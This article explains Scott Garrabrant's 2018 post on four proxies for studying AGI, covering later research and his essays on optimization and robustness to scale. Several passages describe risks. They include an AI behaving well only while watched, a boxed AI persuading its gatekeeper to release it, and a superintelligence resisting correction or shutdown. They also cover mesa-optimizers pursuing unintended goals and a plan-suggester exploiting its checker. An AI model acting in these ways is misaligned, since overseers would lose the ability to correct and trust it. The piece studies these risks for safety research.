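# Scott Garrabrant on what machine learning, humans, groups and mathematics can tell us about AGI

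## What problem was Garrabrant's post written to address?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Today's AI systems are mostly built with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Much alignment research concerns AI that did not exist when the field began, namely AGI and the superintelligent AI that might follow it and outdo humans at nearly every intellectual task.

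Researchers who want to make AGI safe need some way to learn about it in advance. In *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2018) described the strengths and faults of four kinds of thing that people can already study for this purpose. He published the post on 31 January 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum where a good deal of the early writing on alignment appeared.

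### The missing feedback loop

Garrabrant thinks much of the difficulty of AI safety comes from a lack of useful feedback loops. Engineers have made most technology safe by repeatedly testing designs and fixing what fails. A bridge engineer, for example, can load a test span until it breaks, look at where it broke, and change the design. Nobody had a superintelligent AI to test in 2018, and Garrabrant writes that once somebody does, "it will probably be too late".

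The argument depends mostly on that last clause, which Garrabrant doesn't defend in the post. His readers would have known the usual reasoning. A test is only useful if the people running it can survive a bad result and act on it. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, since correction would keep it from reaching those goals, and by assumption it would be better at planning than they are. So once a test revealed a serious problem, people might be unable to run another.

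In a comment under the post, Garrabrant listed six questions for discussion. In the last, he asked whether takeoff might be slow and the stand-ins all bad, in which case researchers would just have to wait for real feedback. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it took decades, people could test each generation of systems before building the next.

This objection is serious, but it weakens the post less than it might seem to. A test on this year's system is evidence about next year's only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, and somebody has to judge whether they are. A slow takeoff would make that judgement easier, because each step would be smaller, but somebody would still have to make it.

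Garrabrant's own answer is to study something else in the meantime. He calls such a stand-in a proxy: a system that people can examine now in place of a future superintelligent AI. He names four, in this order:

- modern machine learning systems, on which researchers can run quick experiments;
- humans, who are on at least some measures the most intelligent systems that anyone can study directly;
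- groups, a heading under which he puts human organisations and also evolution;
- abstract models, which are mathematical descriptions of idealised agents that people study by proof and not by observation.

In this post, a proxy is a whole system that stands in for another system. Shortly before, Garrabrant had been writing about another sense of the word used in alignment research. In discussions of Goodhart's law, a proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal, as an exam mark stands in for what a pupil knows, and problems start when someone optimizes hard for the measure. The two senses are related. Garrabrant warns that each of his four proxies will also fail if someone uses it in the wrong way, and he asks readers to pay attention to where each one works and where it doesn't.

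One commenter asked whether Garrabrant wanted to find out how the first AGIs would behave, what they would be capable of, or what intelligence is. Garrabrant replied that he meant all of these, along with general orientation and what people should concretely do. This breadth helps explain why he wanted several proxies. For example, someone might use the human brain to guess how much hardware AGI needs but learn nothing from it about what an AGI would want.

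Garrabrant writes that the four proxies "are not opposed to each other" and that the right strategy is to learn from all of them. He worked on mathematical theory for a living, but his post doesn't argue for theory over experiment. He ranks only groups, which he calls probably the worst of the four. He says machine learning gives fast, quantitative results and is likely to resemble whatever AGI turns out to be, and he warns that lessons from abstract models may be very hard to apply to real systems. When commenters objected to his categories (some thought evolution didn't belong with groups), he answered that the taxonomy wasn't that important to him and that he wanted people to be aware of the proxies they had to work with.

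Other researchers were examining the same lack of knowledge about AGI at about the same time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covers the field's work up to May of that year, including work on how best to think about AGI given how little anyone then knew about it.

### Intuitions and mathematics as data

The post's title puts intuitions beside data, which is a little odd because in most sciences researchers use hunches to form hypotheses and data to test them. Garrabrant sometimes distinguishes the two. For instance, he says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* draws its intuitions mainly from machine learning, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind try to use machine learning as a main source of data. But he puts both under the same proxy and gives them the same list of pros and cons.

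He doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is practical. With no superintelligent AI to measure, a single observation can't settle much, and studying a proxy mostly changes what a researcher expects. Suppose a researcher watches a small game-playing program discover a bug that gives it unlimited points. The log of scores is data, but the researcher later applies to AGI the intuition that strong optimizers (systems that search through many options for the one that scores highest) will find loopholes their designers missed. Knowing where an intuition came from helps you judge when to distrust it, since one formed on weak systems may hold only because those systems were weak.

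Counting mathematics as a kind of empirical data is a bigger step. Garrabrant again gives no argument for it in the post, but one isn't hard to reconstruct. A mathematician who works out what an idealised agent would do doesn't know the answer beforehand, and the proof can be as surprising as an experiment. Suppose somebody proves that, in a certain class of environments, an ideal agent with almost any goal will act to keep itself running. To learn anything about AGI from this fact about the ideal agent, one has to judge that a real AGI would resemble that agent closely enough. An experimenter working on a present-day model has to make the same sort of judgement.

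Garrabrant asks in one of his discussion questions whether readers disagree with this, and there are decent grounds to. A measurement can show that a belief about the world is false, whereas a theorem shows what follows from definitions that a mathematician chose. If those definitions leave out something important about real AI systems, further proofs from them won't reveal it. Garrabrant concedes part of this when he writes that nobody can observe abstract models directly and that proofs give only some of their properties.

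So mathematics counts as "data" in the loose sense of new information that ought to change someone's mind, but only poorly in the strict sense of observation. The loose sense seems harmless for Garrabrant's purpose, but it makes it easy to forget that a theorem can be correct and still have no bearing on the machine that somebody eventually builds.

### Garrabrant in 2018, and how readers took the post

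Garrabrant wrote the post while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI called him the research lead of its agent foundations program in its April 2018 newsletter. Agent foundations is the attempt to find a mathematical theory of what it means to have beliefs and goals and act on them, and of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

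One product of the program was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The same newsletter mentions that Garrabrant presented it at a workshop for economic theorists. Garrabrant says in his post that the program worked almost entirely with the fourth proxy.

Garrabrant wrote the post during a run of public writing that he traced to a contest, the AI Alignment Prize. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), who ran the contest, gave him the $5,000 first prize in its first round for "Goodhart Taxonomy", which sorts the ways that optimizing for a stand-in measure can go wrong. He commented under their announcement that the piece had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Finishing it got him writing in public. The second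 round opened on 15 January 2018, and he published the post on proxies sixteen days later.

Garrabrant's post did well on LessWrong, where it has 89 points and 27 comments. The site's moderators curate a small number of posts for wider attention, and the one who chose this post wrote that it moved an important problem forward. The moderator also praised it for being concrete, simple and easy to understand, and granted that people could argue about the exact categories. MIRI (2018) listed the post in its newsletter of 25 February. Most of the approval was for organising ideas clearly, which seems fair, since Garrabrant reported no new result.

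He waited until the last minute to enter the second round, hoping that one of his posts would emerge as the obvious choice. None did, so he entered four together and asked the judges to pick. He listed them in decreasing order of votes and increasing order of his own opinion:

| Post | Place by votes | Place in Garrabrant's own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "Robustness to Scale" | 1 | 4 |
| "Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI" | 2 | 3 |
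| "Don't Condition on no Catastrophes" | 3 | 2 |
| "Knowledge is Freedom" | 4 | 1 |

In the same comment, Garrabrant wondered why his preferences were the exact opposite of the voters'. Perhaps his older ideas were better, since they had survived longer, but no longer excited him because they were old to him. Or perhaps the difference was noise, which is hard to rule out with four posts.

The judges accepted all four. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the results that April, after receiving 37 entries, and gave Garrabrant the second prize of $4,000 for a set of posts that included this one. They described each post as "a small but noticeable step forward" and thought the set made a sizeable contribution. First prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two of the three people who wrote the literature review, for a mathematical paper on how idealised learning agents can become misaligned.

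### From MIRI to Resolution

Garrabrant stayed at MIRI for another six years. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. MIRI had considered alternatives, such as changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, before deciding to part ways. It did not say that the mathematics had been wrong or uninformative.

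In the summer of 2026, Gillen announced a new team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He lists its members as Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and himself, and says they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI group. The announcement was online by early September.

Resolution is a nonprofit that started in June 2026 as Sequent and was only a few months old at the time. Clark (2026) reported the launch on 15 June in *Import AI 461*. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. They changed the name two weeks after the launch because a startup that works on formal verification was already using it, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. They plan to have 40 to 80 full-time staff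 within two years. Their first funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, committed $108 million outright and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Resolution's founders describe their problem in terms close to those of the 2018 post. In the launch announcement, Resolution says it wants principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in settings people control, such as training and testing, will carry over to settings they can't easily control. It also combines sources, using theory and experiment to catch errors in each other.

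The biggest change is in the speed of the mathematics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how one Resolution researcher directed AI agents to write a computer-checkable version of a major theorem that singular learning theory relies on. The job took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000, and the agents produced around 600,000 lines of code. A proof checker reports a faulty step almost at once, so people who work with abstract models now have a quick feedback loop of their own. It checks only whether the mathematics is right, not whether real AI systems resemble it.

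Gillen thinks the new team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives a higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. He joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up the research, and he says it isn't clear how much it will.

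## What does each of the four proxies show, and where does it mislead?

In *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, Garrabrant gives each proxy a few sentences of pros, cons and examples. He was writing for people who already knew the examples, so he explains almost none of them.

### Machine learning systems

Researchers can change a machine learning system, run it again and compare the numbers, often on the same day. If AGI resembles today's systems, as Garrabrant expects, the lessons should carry over fairly easily.

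Garrabrant claimed only a loose resemblance between machine learning and AGI. When a reader asked whether people in the field agreed, he called his claim "rather weak". He was including designs that use machine learning only in part, and he allowed that the systems might become far more transparent on the way to AGI. He was also guessing what people will build, whether or not anyone has solved alignment by then.

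His examples are two research agendas and a set of test environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) restates worries about AGI as faults that an ordinary robot or game-playing program could have. One such fault is a negative side effect, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its reward doesn't depend on vases. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) is MIRI's agenda of this kind, and includes the problem of getting a system to do a task well enough without taking it to extremes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, is a set of small grid worlds that a program moves through square by square. One tests whether the program behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Everitt and colleagues describe all three as attempts to bring "lofty" AGI problems down to machine learning.

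The first drawback is that these systems are opaque. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers, and researchers can see what it does much more easily than why it does it. Garrabrant points out that people may eventually have to solve this problem anyway, but that doesn't help researchers who want data now.

Writing before large language models, he also worried that the systems weren't very smart, and that a superintelligent one would differ in kind. A safety method can then look sound only because the AI lacks some ability. Suppose a company trains an AI by penalising whatever bad behaviour its reviewers catch. This may work very well on a system that can't tell when it is being watched, but a system that can tell could also avoid the penalty by behaving well only under review. Experiments on the weaker system would have supported the method no matter how many were run.

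### Humans

Garrabrant uses human cleverness partly to catch this kind of mistake. If a program has been maximizing a score for weeks without cheating, a person can look for a way to cheat. If they find one, the program probably behaved well only because it was unable to find it, and a scaled-up version might succeed.

Humans are also the only intelligence we know from the inside, but Garrabrant doesn't think this helps us much. Even with the inside view, people find it very difficult to understand how they work, and they can hardly modify themselves to find out. He thinks humans are the hardest of the four proxies to discuss rigorously.

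One reader objected that people with self-knowledge and a lot of empathy can predict others very consistently. Some can, but predicting a person doesn't require knowing how their mind works. You may see that a friend is about to lose their temper without being able to explain how you knew. Empathy also works by imagining yourself in someone else's place, so it's likely to fail on something that isn't much like you. This is how people end up anthropomorphizing AI, and Garrabrant especially worries that they will attribute human goals to it.

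Estimates of the hardware that AGI needs are safer, since they use only the brain's size and speed. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If each carries ten signals a second, and a computer needs one operation to imitate each signal, a machine that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough. All three input figures are rough, and the number of operations per signal is close to a guess, so published estimates differ by many powers of ten.

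Everitt and colleagues mention two forecasts based on copying a brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated technology trends to the point where a computer could emulate a brain, and predicted AGI around 2029. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed the argument more carefully and would only say that AGI will come this century. Everitt and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. An emulated brain avoids this objection, unlike a bare hardware estimate, because the copy includes whatever the brain does with its hardware.

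Garrabrant also uses humans to set lower bounds on what is possible, and he gives the AI box experiment as an example. This is a role-playing game that Eliezer Yudkowsky first ran in 2002. One player acts as an AI that can only send text to the outside world. The other is a gatekeeper, who has said beforehand that no argument would persuade them to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, and both gatekeepers released him. He has never published the conversations.

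If a person can do this, an AI that is better than people at persuasion should be able to do at least as much. But if both gatekeepers had kept the box closed, we would have learned about Yudkowsky's limits and very little about a superintelligent AI's. The games are also a weak test, because a player loses little by opening an imaginary box.

### Groups

Garrabrant thinks a group can be more transparent than a single person, because its members have to communicate to get anything done and an outsider can often read what they write to each other. But what the outsider reads may be inaccurate or incomplete. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, a write-up of an experiment in group problem-solving, said that if everyone in a bureaucracy just did their job, you could see what was happening by following the official flow of information, but that in a real bureaucracy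 people also tell the boss what the boss wants to hear and gossip at the water cooler.

Groups are perhaps the most alien agent-like things anyone can examine directly. A company may spend decades pursuing something that none of its employees much cares about, and thinking about how it does so can help someone who pictures every agent as a person. Groups also make it obvious that an agent consists of smaller parts, which is true of all agents but easy to forget about humans.

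Garrabrant still ranks groups last, because they often barely act like agents and end up harming themselves. A commenter replied that it's easy to think a group is incompetent when you judge it by a goal it isn't pursuing. For example, a ministry that does badly at its official task may be very good at protecting its budget. Another reader suggested nation states as a further example, since police officers must enforce a stupid law as written once parliament has passed it.

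Garrabrant warns against passing the buck, which means explaining intelligence by pointing to a part that is itself intelligent. His example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. The method predicts well only if one of those programs already predicts well. In a world full of intelligent behaviour, that program may need to be about as capable as the whole method, so the averaging doesn't explain where the intelligence comes from.

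Under groups, Garrabrant also lists proposals to build a capable AI from many smaller ones. One is the engineer Eric Drexler's sketch of how to keep AIs specialised. According to Everitt and colleagues, Drexler argues that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the process as a whole is superhumanly intelligent, without containing a goal-directed agent. They caution that a system made entirely of specialised tools might still acquire the properties of an agent.

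Evolution was his most contested example. One commenter found it jarring to see evolution listed under groups, and another suggested a separate category for "other optimization processes" such as insects, birds and evolution. A third pointed out that our social intuitions help us with groups of humans but hardly at all with insects or natural selection. A defender of the grouping replied that in both cases many agents optimize for something and something very different happens as a result. Garrabrant said he wished he had included an "other" category but wasn't going to redo the post. The third commenter's point seems right to me as a matter of method, but the classification matters little because we can learn the same lessons from evolution under any heading.

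One of those lessons is an upper bound on how hard it is to produce intelligence. Garrabrant measures the difficulty in bits of optimization, where each bit halves the possibilities, so picking the best of 1,024 designs takes ten bits. If someone could estimate how many bits natural selection, which has no foresight, needed to produce the human brain, they would know an amount that was enough at least once. That estimate may mislead because only beings whose evolution succeeded can make it. Evolution may have been lucky, and the same amount of selection might usually fail.

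The idea of an optimization daemon also comes from evolution. A daemon is an optimizer with its own goal that arises inside another optimization process. Natural selection favours genes that spread, and it produced human brains, which can plan. But people mostly don't plan to spread their genes, and some decide to have no children.

Garrabrant and four coauthors developed this idea for AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). They call a system an optimizer only if it itself searches, guided by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer. They call the training algorithm, which does search, the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

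The network's objective can differ from the one its programmers used in training. In one toy example, a program learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the programmers can't tell which from its scores, because both work equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a program that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors.

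Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the older term "optimization daemon", which they thought was potentially misleading because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and has anthropomorphic connotations. This is a little awkward for the 2018 post, which recommends groups as a check on anthropomorphism. Hubinger and colleagues also say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, though to some extent they treat it as an existence proof. That modest use seems safe, but later writers have disputed how much more evolution can tell us about training.

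### Abstract models

A mathematician can use an abstract model to ask what the best option would look like, even if nobody could ever find it, while the other three proxies are limited to optimizers that exist. Garrabrant thinks such models have more potential for rigour than the others, and that conclusions from them often apply to many concrete systems.

His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. As Everitt and colleagues explain, it goes with a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

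$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in it, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

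No real computer could do this, and the idealisation hides some of the hardest problems. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A real agent doesn't, so it may have to decide how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. Garrabrant tried to address this problem in his work on logical induction.

He also credits abstract models with two ideas that appear throughout the literature on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that essentially any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very intelligent AI whose goal is to compute digits of π needn't ever decide that this is pointless. Convergent instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving almost any final goal.

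Neither idea, as usually stated, is a theorem, and the second has exceptions. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might choose to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. You would miss this in a model with only one agent. Garrabrant's warning that such results may be hard to apply to real systems covers cases like this.

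### Can large questions be split into small ones?

Garrabrant brings up one practical question under both humans and groups. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had proposed amplification as a way to train an AI on tasks too hard for any person to do or to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
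2. Copies of the current AI answer these, and the person combines their answers.
3. The AI learns to give the combined answer directly, without the splitting.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved AI.

At first the AI answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. Then it learns to answer the questions that the person can answer unaided, then those that the person can split into such questions, and so on. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. But this works only if people can split hard questions into easier parts.

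Garrabrant expected evidence from Ought, a nonprofit that planned to test this on humans. Ought (2018) wanted to learn whether people can answer difficult questions by working on small pieces when nobody working on a piece knows the big picture. Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that autumn in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing notes and code to the next. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle. The programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four, spending 48 hours in total.

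One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. A participant recalled sometimes using the whole turn to read a ten-page document. Things went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably inefficient for inexperienced players. The data don't support much more, since they spread the players thinly over the puzzles.

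In 2019 Ought began asking people to split up the work of checking an answer instead of the work of producing it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subquestions. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers of two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, who had read a whole music review. The judge could ask them questions, and each question went to a new judge in the same position. The trees still grew too large. One took over two months and 195 assignments without reaching an answer.

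Ought (2020) then tried short, fixed arguments about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step. It analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When others judged arguments of a few steps, their combined verdict was right for 34 of the 49 claims, whereas calling every claim false would have been right for 25. However, Ought chose the cut-offs for that result after seeing the data, and accuracy fell as low as 55% with other cut-offs. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps. Commenting on Evans's (2020) summary, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any follow-up.

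The evidence from groups is more hopeful. Christiano and colleagues observe that organisations often do far better than individuals, despite politics and conflicting interests. Copies of one AI trained only to answer the question in front of them should have less trouble with both. They can also work one after another, and training makes progress if together they do even slightly better than a single copy. But in most organisations, people working on one part of a task know what the whole task is for. Ought's participants often didn't, which may be much of the reason they struggled.

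Garrabrant didn't apply machine learning or mathematics to this question, but both can illustrate it. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing tasks, such as applying a shuffle of 64 items many times over. This task can be split into smaller ones. For example, you can apply the shuffle twenty times by applying it ten times and then ten times again. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so they acknowledge that the experiment provides no evidence about whether humans can split messy real questions.

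Later experiments with language models have the same strength and a similar gap. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, GPT-3 solved 66% of simple arithmetic problems when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly, but its stepwise score fell to 17% when the expressions were nested three deep. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the method worked on a very long version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle for which people already know the right sequence of small steps. On tasks closer to real work, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaReD*, had an AI agent split the tasks based on which tools it had, and raised its success rate by up to 40 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

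Errors matter so much because they compound. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 37% of the time. If three workers do each step and the majority answer is used, this rises to about 97%. The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Ought's participants shared a tendency to believe claims, including false ones, and a majority vote doesn't correct an error that most of the voters share.

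Splitting tasks badly can also make both the resources needed and the errors grow sharply as the tasks get larger, according to a mathematical analysis cited in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025). Such an analysis can compare ways of splitting a task, but somebody has to come up with them first. Ought hoped its participants would discover good ones by playing, but even its own staff had difficulty.

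## Why use mathematics when experiments are possible?

One commenter on *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* was wary of abstract models. They weren't sure that the AI that people build will resemble AIXI, or that AIXI is a natural limit that AI would approach as it improved. They would be suspicious of any result from abstract models that the other three proxies didn't confirm.

Garrabrant accepted "some light suspicion" but didn't want to throw such results out automatically. He said that, very roughly, machine learning, humans and groups mostly give lower bounds on what a future AI could do, while a certain type of abstract model mostly gives upper bounds. He thought large error bars were the right response when the best lower and upper bounds are far apart.

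### Bounds on ability

Suppose one player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the best player anyone has watched always finds it within 15 questions, a future AI should be able to do the same. Mathematics shows that no player, however intelligent, can be sure of finding it in fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no answers can come out in only 512 ways, too few to tell 1,000 numbers apart. You couldn't establish that limit by watching people play, and it would be silly to reject the proof because nobody you had watched ever got down to ten.

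For AGI, the gap between the lower and upper ends is enormous. AIXI needs more computing power than the universe contains, so knowing that no AGI will outperform it rules out very little. But Garrabrant thought the lower end could be raised a good deal by starting with a human and imagining more copies of them, more time for them to think, or a better view of their own thinking. Nobody has observed such a person, but this is a modest extrapolation compared with AIXI.

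It's also doubtful that AIXI is an upper bound on everything. It ranks highest under a definition in which the agent is outside its environment and only exchanges actions and observations with it. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on LessWrong, contains the argument that such an agent can't consider the hypothesis that its behaviour depends on hardware that someone could damage or upgrade. It might correctly predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips will show, and still expect to keep thinking as before after someone smashes them. A much less capable robot that knew it had a body might last longer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, surveys this and related obstacles, such as the need for an agent's model of the world to fit inside that world.

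The commenter had a point about AIXI in particular. The claim that nothing can beat AIXI depends on quite a lot of assumptions, whereas the proof about the guessing game holds for every player, however that player works.

Forecasters have since used bounds in a similar way. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends a report that estimates the computing power needed for advanced AI from biological comparisons. According to the reply, most of Yudkowsky's criticism of the report doesn't apply if readers treat the comparisons as bounds, which don't describe how people will build the AI or settle when it will arrive.

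Garrabrant's reply works much less well for goals. Abilities mostly run from less to more, so it makes sense to say that an AGI's ability lies between a human's and an ideal agent's. But it's unclear what would lie between wanting to raise children and wanting to compute digits of π. The closest thing to a bound is a list of possible goals, which includes those found in real systems and excludes any that a theorem might rule out. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost no goals are ruled out, so the list stays very long and we learn little about which goals are likely.

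Suppose a mathematical model implies that most AGIs will resist being switched off, and experiments on existing systems suggest that few will. The two pieces of evidence conflict, and somebody has to work out which is misleading. Until then, large error bars fairly describe our uncertainty, but the bounds argument gives no reason to favor the model. Garrabrant seems to have seen this limitation, since he added that bounds on capabilities are "not the main thing we should be looking for".

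### How a search turns small chances into large ones

Garrabrant gave a fuller case for mathematics on 27 June 2018, in *Optimization Amplifies*. It opens with a puzzle on which he thinks the mathematician is the wrong person to ask. Find the smallest number above 1 that consists entirely of 0s and 1s in every base from 2 up to some limit. If the limit is base 2, 3 or 4, the answer is 2, 3 or 4. If the limit is base 5, the answer jumps to 82,000:

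| Base | 82,000 in that base |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10100000001010000 |
| 3 | 11011111001 |
| 4 | 110001100 |
| 5 | 10111000 |

Nobody had found an answer for base 6. A mathematician would call this an open problem, while a scientist might say that there is clearly no such number. The scientist would reason that about 2<sup>k</sup> numbers of k digits in base 6 use only 0s and 1s. Each has roughly 1.11k digits in base 5, and if those digits are effectively random, each is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5. The expected number of candidates that pass in both bases is therefore about

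$$2^k \times \left(\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1.11k} \approx 0.72^k$$

For 100-digit numbers, that is less than one in 100 trillion, before counting bases 3 and 4. People had also checked every number up to 2,000 digits and found nothing.

Estimates like this can be wrong. For bases 2 to 5, the same crude method gives a chance of under 1% that any solution has eight or more digits in base 5, yet 82,000 is a solution with eight. But after a search of 2,000 digits, the remaining chance for base 6 is so small that an error of that size wouldn't matter. Garrabrant says that if you want the right answer, you should listen to the scientist. He would rather have the world destroyed only if such a number exists than take a 1% chance of destroying it.

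Garrabrant would leave an asteroid, a plague or global warming to scientists, but he thinks AI alignment is different because AI systems optimize, and "optimization amplifies things".

His first example uses random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 with probability of about 0.003%. (Garrabrant writes 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) Now make a million draws and keep the largest. You would expect about 32 of them to exceed 4, and the chance that none does is

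$$(1 - 0.0000317)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-31.7}$$

or less than one in 50 trillion. So something that almost never happens to a typical draw almost always happens to the chosen one. And choosing the best of a million isn't an especially strong search. By the measure in *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference page, it amounts to 19.9 bits, about twice what it takes to pick the best of 1,024.

The second example is about small mistakes in the target. Draw some numbers evenly from between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499. The target is slightly below the middle, so there is slightly more room above it. Any draw above 0.998 beats every possible draw from the low side. If no draw is that high, all of them lie between 0 and 0.998, with 0.499 exactly in the middle, and the winner is equally likely to come from either side. With N draws, the winner therefore comes from the high side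 with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.998^{N}$$

If you move the target to 0.501, the same reasoning applies with high and low swapped.

| Number of draws | Chance of a high number, target 0.499 | Chance of a high number, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

In Garrabrant's example, somebody who got the target wrong by 0.002 would probably never notice with ten draws, but with a million, the same error sends them to the opposite end of the range.

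This example proves a bit less than it seems to. Suppose you wanted the number furthest from 0.501 but used 0.499 by mistake. You would end up near 1 instead of 0, but 1 is 0.499 away from 0.501 and 0 is 0.501 away, so by your own measure you would lose less than half a percent. Such a flip is dangerous only if the two ends differ in some way that matters to you and that the measure leaves out, as when a factory's output figures are the same whether or not it poisons the river. Garrabrant had written about failures of that kind in "Goodhart Taxonomy", but the example doesn't show how common they are.

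Garrabrant says that, as a very rough approximation, scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The second distinction hardly matters unless there is strong optimization, in which case he thinks you need a mathematician's precision even to be approximately right.

Garrabrant adds three disclaimers. His point applies beyond adversaries looking for a weakness, since any optimization disturbs small probabilities and errors. He still wants scientists, and says there is a lot to gain from "getting your hands dirty in experiments". And he is asking for a deep formal understanding, like the one people have of steam engines and rockets, not for certainty that an AI is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

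### Would the plan survive a stronger or weaker AI?

A few months earlier, Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, had turned the same concern into questions that anyone can ask about a safety proposal. He wants a proposal to keep working, or at least to fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He discusses three ways in which they can change:

- **Scaling up.** A plan shouldn't depend on the AI not being too powerful. Suppose a company rewards an AI for high customer ratings and blocks every way of raising them except improving the product. A stronger AI may find a way around the block.
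- **Scaling down.** A plan shouldn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines an AI that takes only actions that its predicted humans would approve of. If its predictions are slightly wrong and it stacks many of them together, the errors may multiply until it is pursuing what looks like a random goal.
- **Relative scale.** A plan shouldn't depend on two parts of a system being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, a suggester that gets ahead may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

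In discussing scaling up, Garrabrant repeats his earlier warning about safety methods that look sound only because the AI lacks some ability. He also suggests a test, which is to ask what would happen if whatever the AI optimizes for were actually maximized. No experiment can answer this, but you can often reason about the result without knowing how the AI would get there. *Optimization* gives a similar example from chess, where you can be confident that Magnus Carlsen will beat you without knowing his next move.

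Garrabrant says he wrote the post to communicate an idea, not to persuade. He allows that people may have to build an AGI that isn't robust to scale and take care not to push it too far. He worried about such plans partly because he thought AI was very early on an S-shaped curve of capabilities, where large differences can appear quickly. If so, people would encounter the scaled-up versions in practice.

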